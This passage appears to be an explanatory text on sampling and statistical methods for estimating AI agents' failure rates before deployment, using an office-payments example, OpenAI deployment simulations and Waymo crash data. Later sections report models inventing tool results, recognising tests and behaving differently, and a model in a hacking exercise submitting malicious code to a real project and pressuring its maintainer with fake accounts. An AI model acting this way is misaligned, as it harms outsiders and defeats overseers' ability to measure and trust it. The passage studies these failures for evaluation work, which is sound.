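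A minimum quota reserves a number of tests for a stratum before the rest of the budget is divided. If the owner reserves 1,000 tests for irreversible actions and divides the other 2,000 by Neyman's rule, the standard error of the overall failure rate is 0.084 percentage points, still lower than under proportional allocation. If none of the 1,000 reserved tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for irreversible actions is 0.3%. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* describes a way to make a similar compromise between Neyman allocation and other rules, with applications at INSEE, the French statistics office.

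The owner may also care more about the cost of failures than about their number. Suppose a failed draft costs the office £1, a bad edit £10 and a bad irreversible action £100. The expected cost of failures per task is the sum of share × cost × failure rate, which comes to about 11p with the guessed rates. Irreversible actions account for 10p of it. To estimate that cost as precisely as possible, the owner multiplies by cost in Neyman's rule:

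tests in a stratum ∝ share × cost × standard deviation

This loss-weighted allocation gives irreversible actions 2,153 of the 3,000 tests. In the table, the standard errors are based on the guessed failure rates, while the last column is calculated as if no test of an irreversible action finds a failure.

| Allocation | Routine | Edits | Irreversible | Standard error, failure rate | Standard error, cost per task | Bound on irreversible actions |
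|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,700 | 270 | 30 | 0.095 points | 5.5p | 9.5% |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.095 points | 1.0p | 0.30% |
| Neyman | 2,112 | 665 | 223 | 0.074 points | 2.0p | 1.3% |
| Neyman with quota | 1,521 | 479 | 1,000 | 0.084 points | 1.0p | 0.30% |
| Loss-weighted | 204 | 643 | 2,153 | 0.20 points | 0.8p | 0.14% |

Splitting the tests equally estimates the overall failure rate as well as proportional allocation does, and it gives a much better bound on the failure rate for irreversible actions. Loss-weighted allocation gives the best estimate of cost, but it more than doubles the error in the overall failure rate because it leaves only 204 tests for 90% of the work.

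The loss-weighted figures also depend on the assumed costs. If most bad payments cost £100 but one in ten thousand costs £1 million, the rare ones double the average cost, and 2,153 tests will probably include none of them. The owner would do better to put very large payments in a separate stratum with its own quota.

### When Neyman allocation does worse than proportional

Neyman allocation relies on the standard deviation in each stratum, which nobody knows before the tests. Neyman warned that a wrong allocation can make the estimate less precise than proportional sampling would. He recommended proportional sampling when surveyors can't say in advance what they will want to measure.

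The most obvious remedy is a pilot, a small first round of tests, but it can work badly when failures are rare. Suppose the owner runs 100 tests in each stratum. An agent that fails on one routine task in a thousand has a 90% chance of passing all 100 of its routine tests. If it does, the estimated standard deviation for routine tasks is zero, and Neyman's rule gives them none of the remaining 2,700 tests. The true standard error rises to about 0.29 percentage points, three times as large as under proportional allocation. The owner wouldn't notice, because the calculated standard error would include nothing from routine tasks, which make up 90% of the work.

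Another approach is to predict which inputs are difficult. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tried this on CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. For each image in a set of standard tasks, they predicted CLIP's chance of labelling it correctly, using either CLIP's own confidence or that of a larger version. They sorted the images into ten strata by predicted chance and drew a random sample from each for people to label.

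The benefit varied widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling for the same precision. On pictures of cars, it needed about a fifth as many. On scenes from a simulated world, it needed just as many, because the predictions hardly separated the images that CLIP got right from those it got wrong.

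Proportional allocation across these strata never did worse than simple random sampling, but Neyman allocation sometimes did. On one set of photographs, the predictions were close to certain for a group of images on which CLIP's results varied considerably, so Neyman allocation gave that group too few labels. After Fogliato and colleagues calibrated the larger model's predictions to match observed success rates, Neyman allocation consistently did at least as well as simple random sampling. They recommend proportional allocation by default and warn that Neyman allocation is riskier when the new inputs differ from those behind the predictions. That risk applies to an office whose agent handles payments for the first time.

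They also tested the difference estimator, which uses predictions after a simple random sample has been drawn. It takes the average prediction over all inputs and corrects it by the average prediction error in the sample. If the predicted failure rate across 100,000 tasks is 0.5%, and the failure rate in a random sample is 0.1 percentage points higher than predicted for that sample, the estimate is 0.6%. Good predictions make the correction small and steady. With uncalibrated predictions, the method sometimes did much worse than ignoring the predictions.

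### Predicting difficulty for language models

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so its confidence in particular words is a poor guide to whether it knows the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, measured uncertainty about meaning instead. A smaller model answered every question ten times. The researchers put the questions whose ten answers all agreed into a base stratum and divided the rest into four strata according to how widely the answers varied.

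Neyman's rule needs the larger model's standard deviation in each stratum. The method substitutes a standard deviation based on how often the smaller model's answers agreed, then adds 0.75 to it in every stratum. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.5, so the adjusted figures lie between 0.75 and 1.25, and a question in one stratum can be at most about 1.7 times as likely to be tested as a question in another. This makes the method much closer to proportional allocation than its name suggests, and protects it if the smaller model's answers are a poor guide to which questions are hard.

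On four sets of questions, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer expert labels than uniform sampling for the same precision (22.9% fewer on average). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 under uniform sampling. In a separate comparison on academic questions, the researchers kept the strata fixed and changed only the allocation. The average squared error, as a percentage of the error under uniform sampling, was 91.4% for proportional allocation, 83.7% for their method and 82.8% for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. At one budget their method apparently beat the true Neyman allocation by five points, so small differences between these figures may be noise.

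Saving about a fifth of the labels is useful when each one takes an expert's time, but it would do little for an owner who needs a hundred times as many payments. The experiments also used only questions whose answers a program could check, and the office's emails and drafts are harder to check that way.

### Adjusting the allocation during testing

If tests run one at a time, the owner can learn the standard deviations along the way. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, proposed a method that avoids giving up on a stratum after a few clean results. It begins with at least two tests in each stratum and then repeats these steps:

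1. For each stratum, work out a range of plausible variances from the results so far. The range is wide if the stratum has had few tests.
2. Pick one variance at random from each range.
3. Use these variances to calculate how much one more test in each stratum would reduce the overall variance.
4. Run the next test in the stratum with the largest reduction, and update its range.

A stratum with few clean tests still has a wide range, so the random pick from it is sometimes high and the stratum gets another test. Morikawa and colleagues proved that the shares of tests eventually settle at Neyman's values, provided each stratum's inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

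In one simulation, they used five strata with failure rates from 2% to 35% and budgets of 100 to 2,000 tests. They compared each method's mean squared error with that of Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. Their method's error was 0.99 to 1.14 times as large, and an equal split's was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large. The error was 4.7 to 79 times as large for a method that always allocated tests by its latest estimates of the standard deviations, because a few tests without a failure could make it stop testing a stratum.

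They saw the same pattern with a real classifier of online comments. They divided the comments into fifths by the classifier's confidence, and its error rate fell from 31.2% in the least confident fifth to 2.1% in the most confident. Of 2,000 labels, the true Neyman allocation assigned 703 to the least confident fifth, the new method assigned 695, and the method that relied on its latest estimates assigned 1,506. The squared error of that last method was about 34 times that of the true Neyman allocation, compared with 1.21 times for an equal split.

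Given these results, an owner without a statistician could reasonably use the equal split, since it loses little precision and can't go badly wrong. The lowest failure rate in the simulation was 2%, twenty times the office's guess for routine tasks, so any method that learns from failures would have fewer to learn from in the office. Morikawa and colleagues also warn that maximising the precision of an average can leave too few samples for small groups that matter for safety, and they recommend minimum quotas.

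### Oversampling rare cases

When failures are very rare, even a well-chosen allocation can take too many tests. To estimate a failure rate with a standard error one-fifth the size of the rate, a tester needs to see about 25 failures. If the agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, a uniform sample would need about 2.5 million tasks.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they look for patients with a rare disease in hospital records. Gronsbell, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Efficient Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings under Stratified Sampling* that researchers may deliberately pick more patients whose bills carry a code for the disease. The codes are imperfect, and in one hospital system only 56% of patients with at least three codes for rheumatoid arthritis turned out to have it when doctors read their charts. To correct for this oversampling, the researchers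 weight each patient by the inverse of the chance of selection, so a patient from a group sampled at one in fifty counts as fifty patients.

The office could do this with a program that flags suspicious tasks. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 100,000 past tasks, and a clerk has time to check 1,000. The clerk checks 500 flagged tasks, each of which counts as two, and 500 of the 99,000 others, each of which counts as 198. If the clerk finds 50 failures among the 500 flagged tasks and none among the 500 others, the estimate is 100 failures in 100,000 tasks, or 0.1%.

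That estimate is much less certain than it looks. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the unflagged tasks could have failed, which is nearly 600 failures. One failure among the 500 unflagged tasks checked would have tripled the estimate to 0.3%. Oversampling works well when the flag catches nearly all the failures, and only checking many unflagged tasks can show whether it does.

### Importance sampling

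Importance sampling extends oversampling by giving each input its own chance of selection. The tester includes a larger share of inputs likely to cause failures than occurs in real use, then uses importance weights to adjust the results to real frequencies. Suppose failures occur once in 100,000 tasks, and all of them fall within a recognisable group that makes up one task in a thousand. The failure rate inside the group is then 1%, so 2,500 tests there should find 25 failures, as many as 2.5 million tests drawn at random from all tasks.

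If a tester samples only one group of inputs and that group contains half the failures, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the results won't show the error. Sampling the other inputs at a low rate makes the estimate right on average, but a single failure among them then carries a huge weight. In an earlier experiment on fine-tuned language models, one response accounted for almost all of an estimate.

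Liu and colleagues found this weakness in an existing method for testing language models, which chose questions one at a time based on how uncertain a smaller model was about them. The method did no better than uniform sampling on any of their four sets of questions. When the smaller model was confident about a question that was hard for the larger model, the method was unlikely to select it. If it did, the question got a very large weight and could dominate the estimate. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving every question in a stratum the same weight.

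An importance sampler for an office agent would also need each email's real frequency, which is hard to estimate because almost every email is unique. The owner can avoid this problem by drawing from real emails and changing only the chance of selecting each one. But a tester who writes new emails to cause failures has no real frequencies for calculating weights, and so can't use those results to estimate a failure rate.

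### Extrapolating from many samples

A tester can also study how close the agent comes to failing on inputs it usually handles correctly. A language model generates its words partly at random, so it may handle the same input correctly 99,999 times and fail once. A tester with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular bad reply, such as one that approves a fraudulent invoice, without waiting for it to occur.

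Suppose the tester does this for 1,000 real emails. For 100 of them, the chance of the bad reply is above one in a million. For ten, it is above one in 100,000, and for one it is above one in 10,000. Emails become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in the chance of failure. If the pattern continues, a million emails should include about 1,000 with a chance above one in 10,000, and about one with a chance above one in ten. The tester could therefore predict that an email with such a high chance of failure will eventually arrive, even if none of the 1,000 tested emails produced a failure.

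The forecast holds only if the pattern continues beyond the data. If the pattern levels off, the tester has raised a false alarm. The forecast might also miss a different type of email, because a newly invented trick need not follow the pattern among ordinary emails, just as Ariane 4's flights did not reveal that a number would become too large on Ariane 5. The calculation also covers only bad replies that the tester has thought of and can write down. It is much harder for failures that develop over dozens of tool calls, because each call changes what the model sees next.

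### Tests made up of hard cases

Testers often collect the hardest inputs they can find and don't adjust the results for that selection. This works very well for finding faults. If the owner gathers 200 awkward invoices and the agent mishandles 40, the office has 40 mistakes to learn from. At the guessed overall error rate of 0.28%, a random sample of 200 real tasks would most likely contain no mistakes.

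The 20% failure rate applies only to awkward invoices, not to payments in general. If one payment in a thousand is this awkward, these failures affect 0.02% of payments, but if one in four is, they affect 5%. The results can't show which is closer to the truth, because the owner chose the invoices for their difficulty. They also can't put an upper limit on the overall failure rate, since the agent may have weaknesses that the owner didn't think of.

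Retesting only the failures can also mislead. Suppose the agent has a random one-in-five chance of making a mistake each time it processes an awkward invoice. If the owner reruns the 40 that went wrong, about 32 will succeed, even if nobody has changed anything. The owner should rerun all 200, preferably several times, and add new invoices chosen without regard to the old agent's mistakes.

The owner can include hard cases in a failure rate by making them a stratum and estimating how common they are. A clerk could look through 500 randomly chosen payments and count the ones with handwritten or two-currency invoices, which takes much less work than testing the agent on all 500. The owner would then draw test cases at random from that stratum and weight the results by the stratum's share of all payments. The stratum's definition has to depend only on the invoice, because nobody can count "invoices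 the agent gets wrong" without first testing the agent on them.

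## Experiments comparing test results with behaviour in use

Reweighting can correct a test that has the wrong mix of inputs, but it assumes that the agent treats a payment the same way in a test as in real use. To check this, a developer can forecast failure rates from tests, release the system, and count how often it fails.

Computer-vision researchers have made part of this comparison by rebuilding old test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new pictures for two standard tests, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Classifiers lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on one test and 11 to 14 on the other, but their ranking barely changed. Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that a bias in how the new pictures were selected explained most of the drop on the second test, leaving under four points unexplained.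 The same year, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that scored equally well on the usual test and differed only in arbitrary details, such as their random starting values. The models performed differently on blurred pictures and on eye scans from an unfamiliar camera. Miller and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on familiar and on shifted pictures usually rises together, but Teney and colleagues (2022) found real datasets where one falls as the other rises.

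### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues asked whether past conversations could predict how a new language model would behave after its release. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
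3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix written grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have another model use them to count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

Every message has the same chance of selection, so the mix of topics matches recent use without anyone having to list the categories. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, traffic from customers' own software and conversations with attached files. Most of an office agent's work would fall into these excluded groups.

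The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, extremist propaganda, help with violent crime and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Eight concern dishonest or evasive work, such as inventing a tool's results, claiming to have finished a task, or asking needless questions instead of doing it. The last is the model stating in its reasoning that it is being tested. All are rare, with GPT-5.4's rates in real use ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

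Two forecasts that took less effort to produce served as baselines. One assumes that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Like any test made up of hard cases, it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, so Williams and colleagues converted its scores into rates by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models. Challenging Prompts covers only nine of the harmful-content categories.

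The team filed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. The team did not look at the outcomes until the next day. It later found two errors in the baselines, and correcting them made the simulation look worse in comparison. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

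### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which both methods made a forecast and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no violations from any model and therefore predicted no change. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the Challenging Prompts in seven of ten, which is a much weaker result for the simulation.

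The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 model-category pairs. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast will rank them roughly right and produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed.

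| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking needless questions | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of its forecasts as a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. The simulation correctly forecast that false reports about tools would triple. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was about 21 times too low. It implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the rate tripled.

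For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were closer than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate moved at least 1.5-fold, and in only three of the nine where the rate moved less. This makes sense, because the old rate is an excellent forecast when little has changed. But nobody knows before a release which rates will move, so a developer can't rely on the simulation only where it does well.

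The comparison also used the same grading model, with the same instructions, to produce both the forecasts and the "real" rates. If the model misses a subtle form of deception in the simulation, it will probably miss it in real conversations too, so the forecast will look accurate despite the error.

### Changed inputs and unfaithful tests

A forecast can be wrong because people bring the new model different work, or because the test doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two with an extra simulation, run after the release. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, so that the inputs matched and only the conditions differed:

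- Comparing this simulation with GPT-5.4's real rates gives the error from an unfaithful test environment.
- Comparing it with the original simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's conversations, gives the error from changed inputs.

For the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the software that served real users, and they say they have since fixed this.

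Bounds for shifted inputs allow for changes in how often each kind of task occurs, but they assume that the failure rate measured on each kind is accurate. If a copy of the office's payment system responds faster than the real one, or never times out, the agent's measured failure rates may be wrong for every kind of task, even if the owner has worked hard on the mix of inputs.

The error from changed inputs was also small partly because GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by about three months and served the same people in the same product. Williams and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do, such as gaining access to a bank account. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this drift, but it still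 suggests using the most recent conversations available.

### Simulating an agent's tools

In a chat, the next reply depends mostly on the text so far. An agent's next step also depends on files, databases and websites that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the result of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent. To make the invented results realistic, they gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

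They then showed a judge, also a language model, one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A convincing simulation doesn't necessarily produce accurate failure rates, but when GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

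An office that reruns its old tasks on a new model could use the same aids, though the original session helps less when the new model takes very different steps.

### Public conversations and rare failures

Outside auditors don't have a company's private logs. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. These date from 2023 and 2024, and the users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their chats. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. An auditor could use the public conversations to estimate roughly how common a misbehaviour is, but not to detect a modest change in its rate.

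Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for dishonest and evasive behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Rare failures are hard to measure even with the best data. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Oversampling risky conversations might make it possible to measure rarer failures, but old conversations can't show what a model will do with abilities that no earlier model had.

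The lowest detectable rate is higher for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. The audit found no new kind in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, so Williams and colleagues ruled out any new kind more common than about 3 in 100,000. This limit is almost seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because they relied on the audit to catch only behaviour that appeared at least ten times and allowed for as many as ten new kinds. Their evidence that the audit works comes from one success. Running it on a simulation of GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release, but calculator hacking was relatively common.

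### Tests that models recognise

To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce transcripts in real conversations, simulated conversations and traditional tests, including coding problems, a mathematics exam and tests for deception. Separate runs of GPT-5.2 then read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. These runs labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

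The clues that a conversation was a test were mostly in its format, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for unprompted mentions of being tested, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. In tests of its honesty and obedience, the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts, compared with about one in 5,500 real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally, such as what a grader might want, in 62% to 76% of the test transcripts and about 0.1% of real conversations.

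Suppose the office's agent fails on one payment in ten when it takes the payment for real, and never fails when it takes it for a test. It recognises 99% of test payments, and mistakes 5% of real payments for tests. Its failure rates are then:

in testing: 0.01 × 10% = 0.1%

in use: 0.95 × 10% = 9.5%

Even if the test payments matched the real ones in supplier, currency and amount, the result would still be too low by a factor of 95. Whether a payment looks like a test to the agent is a hidden feature that splits the payments into two strata, and nearly all the test cases come from the stratum that is rare in use. The owner can't reweight the test cases without knowing which ones the agent recognised as tests, and more tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise.

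This is close to a worst case. A model that recognises a mathematics exam may solve the problems as it would otherwise, and Williams and colleagues found no remarks about alignment testing in their tests of ability. Testers can also remove many of the clues that they are running a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test whose transcripts models could not reliably tell from real use. But the danger is greatest for behaviour that a model would have reason to change under observation, which includes most of what an owner wants to know before removing human review.

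### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that no real person can get hurt. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests ran with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no harm. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

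Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They took the model's summary of its progress, written just before the attack, and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. An owner who tests an agent by asking what it would do with a suspicious invoice should expect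 similar gaps between its answers and its actions.

The researchers also wrote 100 new scenarios to see how common this behaviour was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking task, and the researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
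| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but this is weaker evidence of robustness for GPT-5.5, which refrained mostly because it found no workable way to attack. It might do so in a setting where attacking was easier.

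The replays don't show whether the newer Claude models are safer. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may have stopped attacking because of better training or because they recognised the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which.

GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate how freely it would attack on the real internet, because it wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. The researchers still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of a problem, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. For example, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated in the original incident.

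The replays also don't give a failure rate for ordinary work. Every scenario put the model in the middle of a hacking exercise after its permitted methods had failed, and the results depend heavily on the starting point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays, which began at a different point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

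### Repeating the same test

Because a language model's replies vary from one try to the next, passing a test once may be luck. If a model gives an unsafe reply to a certain request 2% of the time, it has a 94% chance of giving none in three tries, but only a 13% chance of giving none in a hundred.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows an idea from electronics, where engineers use heat and vibration to make faults appear sooner. The method is to send a model the same requests many times, sometimes at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more random. The main comparison used 90 requests from 18 categories of risk, such as fraud and weapons.

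With three tries per request, two small models looked almost equally safe. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N scored 0.978. With a hundred tries at the same temperature, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 3N failed 19.5% of the time. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences in reliability.

But extra tries can't explain the whole gap. An average over three tries is noisier than an average over a hundred, but with the same requests and settings it shouldn't be consistently higher. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The three-try score gave half credit for a reply that avoided the harmful request without clearly refusing it, while the failure rate counted that reply as a full failure. Even with half credit, Gemma would score only about 0.88 over the hundred tries. Some other difference between the two rounds, perhaps in how the replies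 were judged, probably accounts for the rest.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma fails about four times as often as GPT-OSS if only harmful replies count, and 11 times as often if evasive replies count too. If gibberish also counts, the ratio falls to 2.5, because most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. Broadwater converts the rates under this broadest definition into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS, but those figures apply only if users send the same kinds of request as those in the test.

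More capable models are steadier but still inconsistent. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models all scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 86% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success. The gap between these two scores ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points across the 18 models, so a demonstration that allows retries is very weak evidence of how dependable a model is. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

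*Humanity's First Exam* consists of questions that people find simple, but the same pattern appears in more specialised work. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, put 226 questions to each model three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193, wrong every time on 20, and inconsistent on 13. GPT-6 Luna, the least consistent of the 12 models, was inconsistent on 100. In a single round, Luna would have answered about 91 questions correctly on average, more than half of them questions it sometimes got wrong.

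Users can also repeat a question to catch mistakes as they happen. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small language model that Apple lets developers build into their apps, not the specialised version behind Apple's published results. The model's stated confidence was about 99% whether it was right or wrong, and neither the wording nor the length of an answer reliably revealed an error. When the researchers asked each question several times and withheld the answer if the replies disagreed, the share of false-premise questions that got a confident made-up answer fell from 75% to 3%.

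An office could have its agent prepare each payment five times without sending it, and refer the payment to a clerk if the five versions differ. This would catch many errors that vary between runs, but it would take more computing and would miss a fraudulent invoice that the agent accepted every time.

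## Waymo's driving record, overall and by type of situation

The driving software of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is one of the few AI systems with a long record of real use that outsiders can check. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But during the past school year they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways for driving into construction zones.

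### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, its crashes and an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had. Its figures imply these counts:

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
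| Any injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could have affected it. Waymo's method for crash rates, an exact confidence interval for counts of rare events, gives a range of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes for a count of three. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure, so luck can't explain the difference.

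The evidence for single cities is much weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in the Atlanta area, which it reports as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate there could be as high as 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, higher than the human rate of 0.22.

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of total driving in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries, so the 95% reduction doesn't depend on this assumption.

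Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles in the centre of a city and twice elsewhere, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same mix would average 4.8. A Waymo rate of 2.4 would be 50% below the adjusted human average, but only 14% below the unadjusted one. The adjustment is importance weighting applied to the human record, with parts of the city as the strata.

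Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the adjustment can't account for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The adjustment also leaves drunk drivers and old cars in the comparison group. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, suggests that the age of the cars makes little difference. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

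The comparison's largest gap is that it leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a useful comparison. The 95% therefore applies to ordinary streets and can't be used to judge freeway driving, just as the office's log couldn't be used to judge payments.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, did its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix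 to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

Companies don't have to report mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so the institute had to rely on Waymo for that data. The institute concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

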